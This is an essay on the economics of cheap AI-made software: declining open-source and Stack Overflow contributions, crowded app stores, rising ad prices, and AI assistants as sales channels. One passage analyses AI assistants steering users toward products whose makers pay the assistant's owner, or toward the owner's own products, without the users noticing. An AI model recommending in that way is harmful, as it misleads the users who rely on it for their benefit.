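Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, is the best-known case of falling income. Adam Wathan, who runs the company behind it, said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind had more users than before (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said customers discover the company's paid products only through the documentation. The company laid off three of its four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim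 warning for every business*.

Fewer visits explain only part of the fall in revenue, which would have been 40% if each visit had brought in as much as before. Each remaining visit evidently brought in only about a third as much, perhaps because AI can also generate the kind of page designs Tailwind sells.

Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable and others promised within days to sponsor Tailwind CSS, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Koren expects popular libraries to keep finding sponsors but niche ones to suffer, InfoQ (2026) reports, and points out that Linux also began as one person's project.

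Koren's team has since tested the idea more widely. Learner reports that in experiments with six coding models, packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers. This supports the theoretical model's central mechanism but does not yet support its prediction that developers will stop publishing.

Maintainers also complain about the work AI creates for them. Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, argues that AI has made code easy to generate but not to review. cURL used to pay outsiders who found security flaws, but it ended the payments in January 2026 after the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30. If checking a report takes an hour, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about six hours to between 20 and 30.

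Some projects now refuse all outside code. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, asked why he would want someone else to write code if writing it is the easy part. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes projects whose maintainers use AI heavily and want only information from users, such as what is broken or missing. These projects still get bug reports but lose a way to train future maintainers.

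### Contributions since agents spread

The rise in AI submissions looks smaller in project records than in maintainers' accounts. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used activity in 294 popular projects in 2023 and 2024 to predict activity in 2025, then compared the prediction with what happened.

| Contributors | Pull requests, compared with the prediction | Share merged, compared with the prediction |
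|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Returning | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The increase is about 520 pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of them. A few large projects may account for much of the rise, since Kibana, a data-display tool, alone received 181 more a week than in 2024. Returning contributors got about 3% more pull requests merged than predicted, while one-time contributors got about 13% fewer.

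These estimates are rough. They show the share merged falling less overall than in either group, which is implausible because the mix of contributors barely changed. This inconsistency was possible because the researchers predicted each series separately. They also had no comparison group, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. When they tried the same method on an earlier date, it found a false effect on the number of issues people filed, so the 8% fall in issues is unreliable.

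Newcomers may lose out even if the volume of AI-generated submissions is modest. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners, Afroz and colleagues found that 73% would probably tighten automatic checks and 71% would close suspicious submissions without review. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that organisers of coding events now spend mentoring time on unverified AI submissions. It also cites a randomised study in which developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. Any resulting shortage of maintainers might take years to appear.

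Other evidence is more reassuring. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that after adopting AI, projects had slightly more contributors and resolved issues more slowly. It finds no lasting gain in productivity or decline in code quality. Maintainers of important packages are also using AI more. Across 5,682 projects that much other software depends on, the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 (Nesbitt, *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, 2026). Undeclared use would add to that.

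The number of new packages has grown faster since agents arrived, so the predicted collapse has not happened. The model predicts no increase in published packages even when only developers use agents. The growth therefore suggests that agents have made publishing easier too. But the counts include packages nobody uses, and the model predicts a collapse in the long run.

### The fall of Stack Overflow

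Public answers have declined much more clearly than public code. Malo and colleagues report that people asked an average of 112,934 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, a fall of 99%. The decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with questions dropping by 37% between 2017 and 2022. At that pace, people would still be asking about 77,000 a month.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's early effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar forums. Two were programming forums, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had trouble reaching ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the other forums within six months of ChatGPT's release, and were down 15% on average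 over that period. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the comparison forums used ChatGPT too. The data end in May 2023, so they can't show how much of the later collapse AI caused, but it is hard to think of another cause that large.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that new and expert users cut back by similar amounts, and that votes on posts hardly changed. ChatGPT was therefore replacing good posts as well as poor ones.

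Easy questions have since disappeared fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to grade a sample of questions about Python. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. People may still be asking fewer of them, since 15% of 100,000 questions is 15,000 and 54% of 5,000 is 2,700. Hard questions may also go unanswered more often, because the site's response rate has halved from around 80%.

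Han and colleagues also found that posting fell most on topics that already had many posts. This makes the loss somewhat less serious, because another question about a common beginner's problem adds little to public knowledge compared with a discussion of a new or obscure tool.

### Does the free input now have a price?

Existing open-source code will stay free because its licences let anyone use and copy it, but maintaining it could become a new expense. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on a package whose maintainer quits. They could hire a replacement for $150,000 a year, or $150 each. If each company instead had an agent maintain a private copy for $2,000 a year, they would spend $2 million in total. Sharing a maintainer is much cheaper, but every company would prefer to let the others pay, so they may never hire one together.

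Even at $150 each, a company that relied on 2,000 such packages would owe $300,000 a year. Better agents could reduce this cost. If a private copy cost less than $150 a year to maintain, companies would have little reason to share. Stenberg is sceptical for now because he finds AI much better at spotting problems than at fixing them.

Programmers already pay for AI tools that substitute for free public answers. Rich Harris, who created the web toolkit Svelte, notes that paying $100 or $200 a month to develop software has become normal. These subscriptions offer much more than Stack Overflow did, and competition from open-weight models limits what AI labs can charge for them.

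Labs may not have to buy new answers, because their own products can supply them. When an agent suggests a fix, runs the program and the error disappears, the record contains the question and evidence that the answer worked. A lab can train on such records where its users' settings and contracts allow. Johannes Wachs, who co-wrote the 2024 study, once worried that a lack of new public posts would hurt models. Wachs now thinks people still produce this knowledge, "but that's private now".

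Models could therefore keep improving while other programmers and researchers lose access to the material those models learn from. A new lab with few users would have to pay experts for similar material or distil it from a rival's model. The 2024 study warned that this could give the first successful lab a growing advantage. So far, open-weight models have stayed within about a year of the leading models, so private records have not kept competitors far behind.

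Stack Overflow is trying to sell access to its archive of answers. It became a partner of OpenAI in 2024 and announced an answer service for coding bots in June 2026. But the archive mostly describes software as it was when people still posted there, so it will be worth less each year unless somebody writes new answers.

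## The price of reaching users

AI can multiply programs, books and answers, but people have nearly the same amount of time to use them. A seller with one of many similar products has to compete for that time, usually through advertising, a high place in a store's rankings or a recommendation. Whoever controls these channels could gain as software and content get cheaper to produce.

### More products, the same amount of time

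Suppose 100 apps share a million downloads a month, or 10,000 each on average. If the number of apps triples but total downloads stay flat, the average falls by two thirds, to about 3,300. Early use of new apps did stay roughly flat.

Suppose also that the app that appears first in the store's search results gets 20,000 downloads a month. Before the increase, moving into first place gave an average app 10,000 more downloads, and afterwards it gives about 16,700 more. At a profit of $1 per download, the most a seller would pay for first place rises from $10,000 to about $16,700 a month, and three times as many sellers want it.

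Cheap drafts can also make each download less valuable. If competition between similar apps cuts the profit per download to 50 cents, first place is worth about $8,300, less than before the increase. The price of attention therefore rises only if products keep enough of their margin to pay for it. Many newcomers may not bid at all, because someone who makes an app in a weekend may have no money to promote it.

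### Signs of crowding

Developers present their projects on the technology forum Hacker News in posts labelled "Show HN". Malo and colleagues count an average of 3,846 such posts a month over the past year, compared with 823 in early 2022. These posts rose from 3.3% to 12.9% of all stories on the site. Those figures imply that the total number of stories grew by only about a fifth, so many more projects now compete for readers on a site that has grown much more slowly.

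Cnops (2026) estimates in *Is Show HN Dead?* that by January 2026 a Show HN post on Hacker News stayed on the section's first page for about 2.9 hours at busy times. About 37% of Show HN posts never got a vote from anyone but their author, compared with 26% of other posts, though Show HN posts used to do better than the rest. Weaker projects may explain part of the change, since many now look generic according to hubraumhugo's *Analysis of AI-Generated Project Proliferation in Hacker News Show HN Submissions*, which scored 500 project pages for design patterns typical of AI.

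Developers launched 84% more apps on Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). They launched almost 560,000 in the first half of the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025 (TechSpot, 2026). *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that downloads have not kept pace.

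The App Store was also crowded before AI. Sensor Tower's figures imply that developers launched roughly 890,000 apps in 2016. Launches then fell by 48% over the next eight years. At the pace of early 2026, the full-year total would be only about a quarter above the 2016 level. Little-known apps had trouble finding users in 2016 too, so AI has brought that problem back and made it somewhat worse.

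### Queues and limits

Some sites have responded by limiting how much each person can submit. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before journals publish them, limited each author to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that the site's volunteer moderators need time to improve their tools. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests.

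A cap on submissions per author is easy to enforce but doesn't account for quality. Under a cap of two, a researcher with three good papers has to hold one back, while 100 people with one poor paper each can all submit.

Hacker News faced similar pressure. *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reports that more than 600 people supported a request to stop new accounts from posting. Moderators later restricted Show HN posts from new accounts. Apple capped its programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, according to Washenko's *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions* (2026).

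Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day in 2023. Publishers Weekly reported at the time that Amazon had not seen a spike in new books and expected the limit to affect very few publishers. The limit still allows each author more than 1,000 titles a year, so it could hardly have prevented the number of new e-books from later tripling.

Apple relies on reviewing apps and removing weak ones. In June 2026 it began removing low-value apps (Hardy, *Apple clears the clutter out of the App Store*, 2026). In October, small game studios complained that new apps were waiting weeks for approval (Mobilegamer.biz, *App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). One studio had been waiting more than a week for approval of five apps, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours.

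Apple answered that it handled 378,000 submissions a week with an average review time of 1.5 days. Both accounts can be true. If 95% of reviews took one day and the other 5% took 11 days, the average would still be 1.5 days.

Apple also gives priority to updates of existing apps, and a studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz that its updates were still being approved as quickly as ever. The queue therefore costs newcomers money. A new app that would earn $200 a day loses $4,200 during a three-week wait, while an established rival keeps selling.

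### What advertising costs

If crowding makes attention more expensive, advertising prices should rise. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports each quarter how much its average price per ad has changed from a year earlier. The increase was 6% in the last quarter of 2025 and 12% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to Meta (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) gives 14% for the third quarter.

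| Compared with a year earlier | Average price per ad | Number of ads shown | Implied spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +6% | +18% | +25% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +12% | +19% | +33% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +12% | +14% | +28% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +14% | +10% | +25% |

Advertisers kept increasing their spending by at least 25% a year while growth in the number of ads slowed, so the price per ad rose, as one would expect if attention were getting scarcer.

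But Meta also uses AI to choose which ads people see. If better matching makes an ad 14% more likely to lead to a sale, an advertiser can pay 14% more for the ad without paying more per sale. And most of Meta's advertisers sell things like clothes and holidays, which AI has not made more plentiful.

Google's ad prices have risen less. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a click on a Google ad cost 4% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of paid clicks rose 8%. The price increase may be little more than general inflation.

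Individual sellers can see much larger changes than these averages. In *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%*, Jarboe (2026) discusses an advertiser whose costs reportedly tripled, and suggests checking whether clicks became more expensive or the ads slipped to lower positions on the page.

A seller's cost of winning a customer also depends on the share of visitors who buy, so a crowded market can double that cost even when the price of a click barely rises. If a click costs $2 and 4% of visitors buy, each new customer costs $50. If the click price rises 4%, to $2.08, and only 2% of visitors buy because they find several similar products, each new customer costs $104.

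Business software companies were paying more to win customers even before coding agents spread. The research firm Benchmarkit found that in 2024 the median company spent $2.00 on sales and marketing for each dollar of annual revenue it gained from new customers, 14% more than in 2023.

So far, there is only weak evidence that AI-made products have raised advertising prices. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare ad prices in categories where AI has led to many new products, such as PDF tools, with prices in categories where it has led to few, such as plumbing. Neither Google nor Meta includes such a breakdown in its headline results.

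### Commissions and visits from search

App-store commissions have fallen, although crowding would suggest a rise. Apple took 30% of app sales when its store opened in 2008. In 2021 it halved the rate for developers who earn up to $1 million a year, a group that includes most makers of new apps. In April 2025, a US judge barred Apple from charging a commission when users follow a link and pay outside the app, but an appeals court later reopened the question of what Apple may charge.

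Pressure from courts and regulators explains these changes better than the number of apps does. A store can still profit from crowding by charging developers for prominent placement. Apple announced in December 2025 that it would add more ads to App Store search results in 2026. A developer who pays a 15% commission and spends another 25% of sales on such ads gives up 40% of sales for distribution, even though the commission is half what it was in 2008.

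Websites have long relied on free visits from search engines, but AI answers now often make a visit unnecessary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The gap may overstate the effect, because summaries appear more often for questions that a few sentences can answer.

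Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says AI features in the company's search send websites "billions of clicks" a week (PPC Land, 2026). That can be true even if the average search leads to fewer visits than before.

Sites that lose free visits may have to buy replacements. Tailwind's documentation lost 40% of its free visits. A company that lost the same share of 10,000 monthly visits would have to spend $8,000 a month to replace them at $2 a click. Google could then gain from AI answers both by keeping users on its own pages and by selling more ads to the sites they no longer visit. Its search ad revenue rose 17% in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion, but nobody has shown how much of that growth came from sites replacing lost visits.

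### AI assistants as a sales channel

Software companies are starting to sell through AI assistants. In December 2026, Salesforce expanded its partnership with OpenAI to let customers use its sales, marketing and revenue-management workflows inside ChatGPT. A salesperson could ask ChatGPT to update a customer's record without opening Salesforce. According to 刘, Salesforce is exploring charging for these workflows by use.

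The head of another software company told 刘 that AI platforms make it cheaper for specialised software to reach customers. The executive compared the platforms to firms that lay electrical wiring and the software companies to makers of light bulbs, and said the two sides had not yet settled how to share the revenue.

Salesforce also takes a risk by reaching users through ChatGPT. People who never open Salesforce's own program won't see the other products it advertises there, much as programmers whose agents install Tailwind never see Tailwind's paid products. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, also learns which tasks customers care about most, and it already competes with some of the software companies it supplies.

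Personal agents can also make the purchase. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web and buy things through accounts that the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reports. Meta launched its rival, Muse, in the third quarter (Meta, 2026). Meta earned $63 billion that quarter from ads meant to influence people. An agent that compares products on price and features may ignore those ads, which gives Meta a reason to sell merchants some influence over the agent instead.

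The value of such influence depends on how the assistant chooses. Two equally good budgeting apps might each cost $1 a month per user to supply. If the assistant always picks the cheaper one, the makers will undercut each other until users pay little more than $1. If it picks the app whose maker pays the assistant's owner more, and users would accept a price of $10, each maker will bid almost $9 for the recommendation. Users then pay $10, and nearly all the profit goes to the assistant's owner.

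An owner could collect that money through ads, a commission on each sale or a fee for access. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a checkout in ChatGPT that charged merchants a commission on completed purchases, and in early 2026 it began testing ads.

The owner could also recommend its own budgeting app, but that would gain it little if it could already collect almost $9 from an outside maker. If the law capped its commission at $3, recommending its own app would bring in three times as much. A cap would therefore work better alongside a rule against favouring the owner's products. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own shopping service better placement in search results than rival services.

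Competition between assistants limits these charges, since users can leave an assistant that gives them poor recommendations. But users won't leave because of a bias they don't notice, and an assistant with years of a user's history and access to their accounts is harder to replace than a search engine.

### Agents that search for the buyer

Agents could also make products easier to find. Suppose one budgeting app in 100 suits a freelance translator. Trying five at random would give the translator about a 5% chance of finding a suitable one, while an agent that examines 300 would have about a 95% chance. An unknown app could then win customers on merit without advertising, and users would benefit from the extra apps because a close match would be more likely.

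Easier searching should also lower prices. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even a small cost of searching can keep them high. If every shop charges $10 and it costs a buyer $1 in time to check another, one shop can charge $10.50 without losing customers. The other shops can do the same, and the price rises to what a monopolist would charge. An AI agent that checks every shop at almost no cost would prevent this.

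In *Good news*, the investors Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) expect brands to become more important as markets get crowded, but they concede that AI agents that choose products by price could weaken brands. They argue that employees will still prefer a familiar supplier because employees have to answer for the agent's choice. This argument applies more to a payroll system than to a $5 app bought for personal use.

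Early tests suggest that AI agents' purchases depend on more than product quality. Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a simulated online store and found that they bought mostly from a small set of products and were influenced by a product's position on the page. Small changes to a product's description could also greatly increase its sales. Today's models may shop better, but sellers can also use AI to write the descriptions that agents are most likely to choose. Coding agents may similarly concentrate demand, since the packages they often recommend gain many downloads.

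Established channels can also try to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. If large stores can choose which agents to admit, they can charge for access or require shoppers to use the store's own agent. Buyers would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent search exhaustively.

### Network effects and trust

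A product has a network effect if each user benefits from other people using it. Suppose a designer pays $15 a month for a design program that 20 colleagues also use, and values being able to work in it with each colleague at $2 a month. The designer would save $15 a month by switching alone to a free imitation, but would lose collaboration worth $40 a month. No one gains by switching first, even though all 21 would be better off if they switched together.

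Cheap code doesn't change that calculation. Immerman and Rodriguez give the design program Figma as an example, and point out that Salesforce benefits from the outside applications built for it and the specialists who work with it. They work for a16z, which invests in software companies and would gain if they were right. Agents could still weaken network effects by converting files automatically or copying every change between two programs. If that recovered $30 of the $40, the designer would switch.

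Trust is a separate advantage from network effects, because it can protect a product whose users have nothing to do with each other. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine an identical copy of the product that is guaranteed to work as well. A company that stays with its payroll supplier only because it fears mistakes would be willing to switch to the copy. A designer with 20 colleagues on Figma would not, because those colleagues would still be using Figma.

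*Software Got Cheaper to Make. It Also Got Harder to Sell* uses Red Hat to show how valuable trust can be. Red Hat's code had long been free when IBM paid $34 billion for the company in 2019, largely for its support, certification and reputation for reliability. The essay also reports that in March 2026 the research firm Morningstar lowered its ratings of how well 40 of 132 companies could fend off competitors, and raised only two, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. It attributes the downgrades mostly to easier switching, and the upgrades to services that improve as more customers join. These ratings are analysts' judgements about the future, which are weaker evidence than customers' actual choices.

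AI could make trust more or less valuable. When many products are untested, buyers have more reason to prefer a name they know, and customers on the Chinese art site mostly stayed with established artists. But an agent could run thousands of tests on an unknown payroll program in an afternoon, so buyers would rely less on the supplier's reputation. The agent could not test whether the supplier will still be in business in five years or will pay for a mistake, so a newcomer might also need insurance or a guarantee from a larger company.
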